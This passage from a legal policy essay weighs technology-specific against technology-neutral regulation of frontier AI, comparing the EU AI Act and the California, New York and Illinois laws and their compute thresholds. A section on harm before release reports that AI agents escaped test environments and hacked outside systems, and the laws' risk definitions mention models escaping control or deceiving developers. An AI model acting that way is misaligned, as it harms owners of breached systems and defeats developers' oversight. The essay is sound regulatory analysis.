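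The most defensible reply is therefore fairly narrow. Lawmakers should act before a change is visible when a capability is close and could credibly lead to severe, irreversible harm. They can wait for better evidence about most other changes. Accepting this is a partial concession, because the trigger for acting early is then mostly what the technology can do, with very little social use to examine.

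### The case for acting later still

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks lawmakers usually act too early. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes a recurring pattern, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate. Dickinson wants legal responses to "come after the harm, not before the idea". He would let innovation proceed by default and leave courts to apply general law, such as negligence and fraud, case by case.

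His main reason is that legislators cannot know enough. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals, and that some of it does not exist until they have to make a choice. To regulate autonomous vehicles well, a legislature would need to understand their sensors and know how much risk people in each community would accept. He thinks more data doesn't solve this, because people discover some of their preferences only by trying things.

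Mistaken laws can also last a long time. The US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers, and in 1996 extended it to essentially any computer connected to the internet. Its ban on exceeding "authorized access" could then plausibly cover an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy. The Supreme Court did not reject that broad reading until 2021. This is evidence that C in the calculation can be large.

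Dickinson also gives a reason to doubt that industry will reliably get bad restrictions removed. A Mississippi law requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small platform, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Large companies can afford compliance and may even benefit when smaller rivals leave, so the firms with the most influence may have little reason to fight the rule.

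Dickinson shares Bennett Moses's distrust of technology-specific rules, and he praises common-law doctrines because they are built around relationships rather than technologies. But he welcomes the law's delay, which she would have to argue is not a real problem. His position is reasonable for deceptive websites, where a court can order repayment and the seller can change the design. It is much weaker for irreversible catastrophe, because compensation cannot help people who have died. The prospect of a lawsuit deters some dangerous conduct, but a company that could cause a trillion dollars of damage can lose only its own assets.

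*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025), which applies the argument to AI, has the same gap. It argues that "time is not of the essence" because the best policy comes from learned experience, and it uses AI companions as an example of a tool that lawmakers are too eager to regulate. But learning from experience requires people to survive the first bad experience and be able to repair the damage. According to the lateness objection, some harms don't allow this.

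### Rules that lawmakers can revise

Adaptive regulation is meant to avoid the choice between premature rules and dangerous delay. Lawmakers adopt a rule, collect evidence about its effects and revise it at set intervals or when something new happens. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think the choice between bad early rules and inaction is a false one, because it implies that lawmakers can act only once. They would build learning into every stage of regulation, but they admit that political agreement is hard to win and that institutions tend to prefer stability to revision.

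They are right that legislatures can amend laws. In the calculation, a rule that lawmakers can quickly correct has a lower C. If a review date cut C from 10 to 5, the break-even value of q would fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, which strengthens the case for acting early. But amending a rule after a loss doesn't reduce L. A government may be able to rewrite its rules on dangerous pathogens many times, but it can't prevent a release that has already happened.

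*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies but treats extreme risks separately, with strategies such as planning around scenarios that have not yet occurred. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* calls for modular rules, real-time monitoring and several kinds of trigger. Monitoring can help with irreversible harm if smaller failures come first. Aviation authorities, for example, closely track non-fatal failures and have learned a good deal from them about failures that could be fatal. Regulators would have no such warnings if the first failure were catastrophic.

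Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. He distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought people should avoid decisions they could not take in small steps. For irreversible harms, this remedy is closer to precaution than to learning as one goes.

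Revisable rules can also start strict and be loosened later. Crootof and Ard note that a temporary restriction gives regulators time to study a technology before its design and uses settle, and that regulators can require developers to supply information in the meantime. Biologists did something similar in the 1970s, when they paused early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the risks, and then went ahead under tighter laboratory safety rules. No catastrophe followed, though Parson concedes that this may have been due to responsible management or just luck. The pause was also relatively easy to organise, because public funders had leverage over the research and the scientists were a small, closely connected group. A government would find it much harder to pause the work of thousands of hobbyists who already had the kits at home.

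## Whether the approach conflicts with advance rules for frontier models

The biologists of the 1970s could organise a pause partly because there were so few of them. Few companies train frontier models either, so legislatures can regulate them early, and since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws to do so. A lawyer persuaded by Bennett Moses might object that these laws regulate a technology instead of a change in what people do.

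Nobody appears to have used these laws to argue against her or Maas by name. The objection comes from wider debates about AI law, especially over whether the AI Act should have separate rules for general-purpose models.

### What the laws require

The AI Act sets two levels of duty for these models. Providers must generally keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The European Commission can add a model below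 the threshold because of its capabilities or reach, and the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it is an exception.

The three American laws share a template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. California's came first. AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

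All frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release a frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments at each release, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

New York and Illinois add further requirements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which mostly covers ownership and contacts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois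 as the first state to require one.

| Law | Threshold for the heaviest duties | Deadline for incident reports | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | January 2027 |
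| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

None of the four requires a developer to get the government's approval before releasing a model.

The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The legislatures used the bottom of Maas's four layers, technique, to decide which models to cover, and the upper layers to describe the danger.

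The strong reading of the thesis makes sociotechnical change, rather than technology, the object of regulation. On that reading, setting the rules' scope by training compute is a mistake, because nobody's life changes when a training run passes 10²⁶ operations. On the weak reading, the rules can be justified if they respond to a change in what people can do, and the three kinds of catastrophic risk are such changes. The state laws also exclude risks from information already available in a similar form from sources other than general-purpose models. This limits the concern to what the models add, which is close to the question Bennett Moses wants lawmakers to ask.

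### One model, many uses

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on particular uses, such as hiring and policing. ChatGPT, which was not built for any particular use, appeared in late 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. France, Germany and Italy opposed a two-tier scheme for general-purpose models, arguing that the Act should regulate applications and remain technology-neutral, but the final Act included two tiers.

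*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* treats the late addition of a technology-specific chapter to the Act as proof that legislators cannot predict what AI will do. The addition is also evidence against relying on technology-neutral drafting alone. Without it, the Act would have covered only listed uses and been out of date when it took effect.

Supporters of model-level rules argue that regulating use by use would require each agency to examine the same model separately. A flaw introduced in training can affect every product built on the model, and often only the developer can correct it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the fact that one model can have many uses, but argues against regulating at the model level. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer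 code, where the respective worries are unsuitable content, invented citations and security holes. These uses share only technical properties such as computation, which are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm, so rules based on them end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Wang and colleagues therefore want regulators to target use cases and impacts, a position close to the thesis. They are right about children's stories and legal drafting, where testing the underlying model reveals little about the finished product. Their argument is weaker for the dangers that the state laws address, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, because the danger is much the same whether the user reached the model through a tutoring app or a coding tool.

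They also doubt that anyone can reliably evaluate a general-purpose model, because later training and different prompts can change its behaviour. A tester who gets dangerous help from a model has shown that it can provide such help, but failing to get any is much weaker evidence that it can't, since someone may succeed later by adjusting the model. Advance testing can therefore more easily justify holding a model back than calling it safe.

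### Harm before release

A rule about how customers use a model cannot apply before the model has customers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. A law limited to uses such as hiring or lending would not cover such harm, which comes from the developer's own work.

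Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers agents that hack outside systems during testing. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that some think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. An agent that hacks an outside system has reached the real world, but its escape is more like an accident during some other test. The exemption also stops applying once the model is on the market, so the answer may differ between incidents.

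The American laws deal with internal use more directly, since they require a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Their reporting duties are narrower, because a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. Without such harm, an incident counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an agent broke into another company's server without hurting or deceiving anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it.

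Defenders of the thesis have a good answer to the argument from early harm. Running an autonomous agent is an activity, and a legislature could require anyone who does it to keep the agent out of systems it has no permission to enter. This rule would apply before release, whatever the company's size. It might also fill a gap in existing law, because computer-crime statutes usually require that a person intended to gain access. So harm before release is a strong reason for early rules, but a weaker reason to base them on model size.

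### Thresholds that age

Computation is an attractive threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it works poorly if developers learn to build equally capable models with less. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell sixfold each year, a level that first required 10²⁶ operations would require about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two, which is below even the EU's threshold.

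Laws that use a training-compute threshold may already miss some frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their computation had typically been too high, so outsiders may also struggle to tell which models the laws cover.

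The comparison with SB 53 is exact only if Kaplan counted operations the way California does. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. If Kaplan's figures leave out some of that work, a model he puts below 10²⁶ could still exceed that threshold under SB 53. If they include all of it, SB 53 does not require a transparency report for most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had ever trained a model above the threshold, but the main duties concern frontier models, and reporting incidents with other models is voluntary. The EU's lower threshold would cover any model that used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

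A threshold can also become too broad. If computation becomes cheap, many companies may pass 10²⁶ with models that are no longer near the frontier. Crootof and Ard give the example of elevator rules, some still in force, that require a seat for the operator because elevators once needed operators.

Legislatures can reduce the problem by making thresholds easy to change. Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy* proposes keeping basic principles in the main law and changing computation limits through secondary rules. The Commission can already amend the EU's threshold this way. California chose a slower method. Legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, and the Legislature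 can ignore them. The Department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Both considerations favour keeping a computation threshold, although the second favours it less if public estimates are as unreliable as Kaplan reports.

### Regulating the developer

Another option is to attach duties to companies, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Such duties suit the way catastrophic risks arise, because security, internal testing and incident handling are company practices more than features of one model. A company also can't escape them by training its next model more efficiently.

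The states have only partly moved away from computation thresholds. New York's amendments replaced a computation-based definition of a large frontier developer with the $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But the revenue test applies only to frontier developers, and a company becomes one only if it has a model that crosses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. These laws therefore don't cover a rich company whose models all stay below that threshold, and they place only the lighter duties on a start-up that crosses it with little revenue.

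A purely developer-based law would solve the first of these problems but could make the second worse, because revenue measures a company's wealth rather than the danger of its models. Such a law may work while only rich companies can build the most capable models. California's legislators seem aware that this may not last, since they acknowledge in their findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

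If regulation should target sociotechnical change rather than AI technology, a developer-based rule is easier to defend than a model threshold because it regulates what an organisation does. But it is still specific to AI, since someone has to decide which companies count as AI developers.

### From a computation threshold to a general duty

The third step of Crootof and Ard's method includes a choice between neutral and specific drafting, which they treat as a matter of degree. A town could ban AK-47s in a park, or all guns, or all weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. Each rule covers more than the one before and is less clear. The same can be done for the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon:

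1. *Developers must test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.* This rule misses a smaller model trained specially on biology. It wrongly catches a huge model that has no dangerous biological knowledge because its developer removed the relevant material from training.
2. *Developers must test every AI model that could give expert help with a biological weapon.* This catches the smaller model, but misses a conventional program or a hired expert that gives the same help. It may wrongly catch a model built for vaccine research. A developer may also have to test a model to find out whether it has to test it.
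3. *Nobody may supply a tool or service that could give such help.* This reaches the program and the expert, but misses people who already know enough to need no help. It wrongly catches textbooks, laboratory equipment and university courses.
4. *Nobody may cause serious harm to others.* This misses a developer whose reckless release has not hurt anyone yet. It may also miss one whose model helped a murderer, if a court decides that only the murderer caused the deaths. Read literally, it wrongly catches careful surgeons, some of whose patients die.

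The choice also affects who decides hard cases. Crootof and Ard explain that specific rules keep more power with the legislature or agency that wrote them, while neutral rules give more to the courts, prosecutors and companies that interpret them. Under the fourth rule, a company would decide how much testing was enough, and a court might review that decision only after a disaster. This is a serious drawback when the harm is irreversible.

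Crootof and Ard cite Paul Ohm's point that specific rules effectively expire when the technology changes, which forces legislators to look at the problem again. A law on telephone surveillance, for example, would not govern the internet. This may be a benefit, but it is a smaller one for computation thresholds. If developers need less computation each year, the law will stop covering new models even as those models become more capable.

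A law can also be specific about what it covers but flexible about what it requires. Crootof and Ard mention a town that tells people using leaf blowers to "exercise courtesy" and take reasonable steps to limit the disturbance. Similarly, SB 53 has a numerical threshold, but large developers write their own frameworks and choose their own tests. Those duties should become outdated more slowly than the threshold, but their flexibility also lets a developer set itself an easy standard.

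It is probably best to use the first rule to screen models, let officials add others under the second, and keep general liability for harm as a backstop. The AI Act already does the first two for systemic risk. Bennett Moses has no obvious reason to reject this combination on grounds of neutrality, since Crootof and Ard quote her 2005 view that "language cannot be completely technology-neutral".

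### The cloning exception

Bennett Moses and her colleagues had already allowed for technology-specific rules where the technology matches the problem. In their UNSW Allens Hub submission, they give human reproductive cloning as an example. Australia could not sensibly ban the existence of human clones, because identical twins are clones. The ethical objection was to particular techniques for producing clones, so the law had to define those techniques. They also cite biometrics for mass identification and automated weapons that make decisions to kill.

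Frontier models meet this condition only in part. A model that escapes its developer's control fits best, because the danger lies in the technology itself and has no real equivalent without it. Autonomous cyberattacks also fit fairly well. Help with weapons fits less well because human experts can provide it too, though they cannot advise thousands of strangers at once. These dangers correspond reasonably well to highly capable AI models, but none of them begins at 10²⁶ operations, so computation is a rough way to identify such models.

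Whether a rough match is good enough depends on what the threshold does. In the cloning law, the definition determined what was forbidden, so a bad one would have banned legitimate work or allowed what the law was meant to stop. In SB 53, the threshold mainly determines who has to assess risks and publish information. Including a harmless model by mistake would create some unnecessary paperwork for its developer, but leaving out a dangerous one could be far worse, which is a reason to set the threshold low or let officials add models. A ban on training above 10²⁶ operations would need a much closer match.

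The submission also recommends examining the risks of a general-purpose model itself, as well as those of its uses, and repeating the analysis whenever someone fine-tunes the model. The analysis may show that "a specific model should not be used". This advice is mainly about choosing and using models, and does not amount to support for a law like SB 53. But it is hard to reconcile with the strong reading, because it treats the model as something to assess in its own right.

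### Whether the concession leaves anything out

A critic could say that the thesis has become empty. If lawmakers may target a technology whenever it matches the problem, anyone who wants to regulate AI can claim a match. Its defenders would then object only to badly drafted technology-specific rules, which nobody supports.

When Bennett Moses deleted "AI system" from the AI Act's ban on manipulation, what remained was a coherent rule against the same conduct by other means. Deleting "frontier model" from SB 53 would leave large companies with a duty to publish plans for catastrophic risks from their products in general. That duty would cover chemical plants and aircraft makers, which have their own safety laws, and it would no longer be clear which risks or tests the legislature had in mind. The reference to frontier models is therefore useful, while the reference to AI adds very little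 to the manipulation ban.

The thesis still counts against an AI-only ban on conduct that is equally harmful without AI, and against a licence that treats every "AI system" alike, from film recommenders to autonomous weapons. It also puts the burden on whoever names a technology in a statute to show that the problem comes with that technology. This is a more modest claim than the advice to stop thinking about "regulating technology", and many supporters of frontier-model laws could accept it. They would then have to defend the numerical threshold they chose, which is difficult if some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below it.
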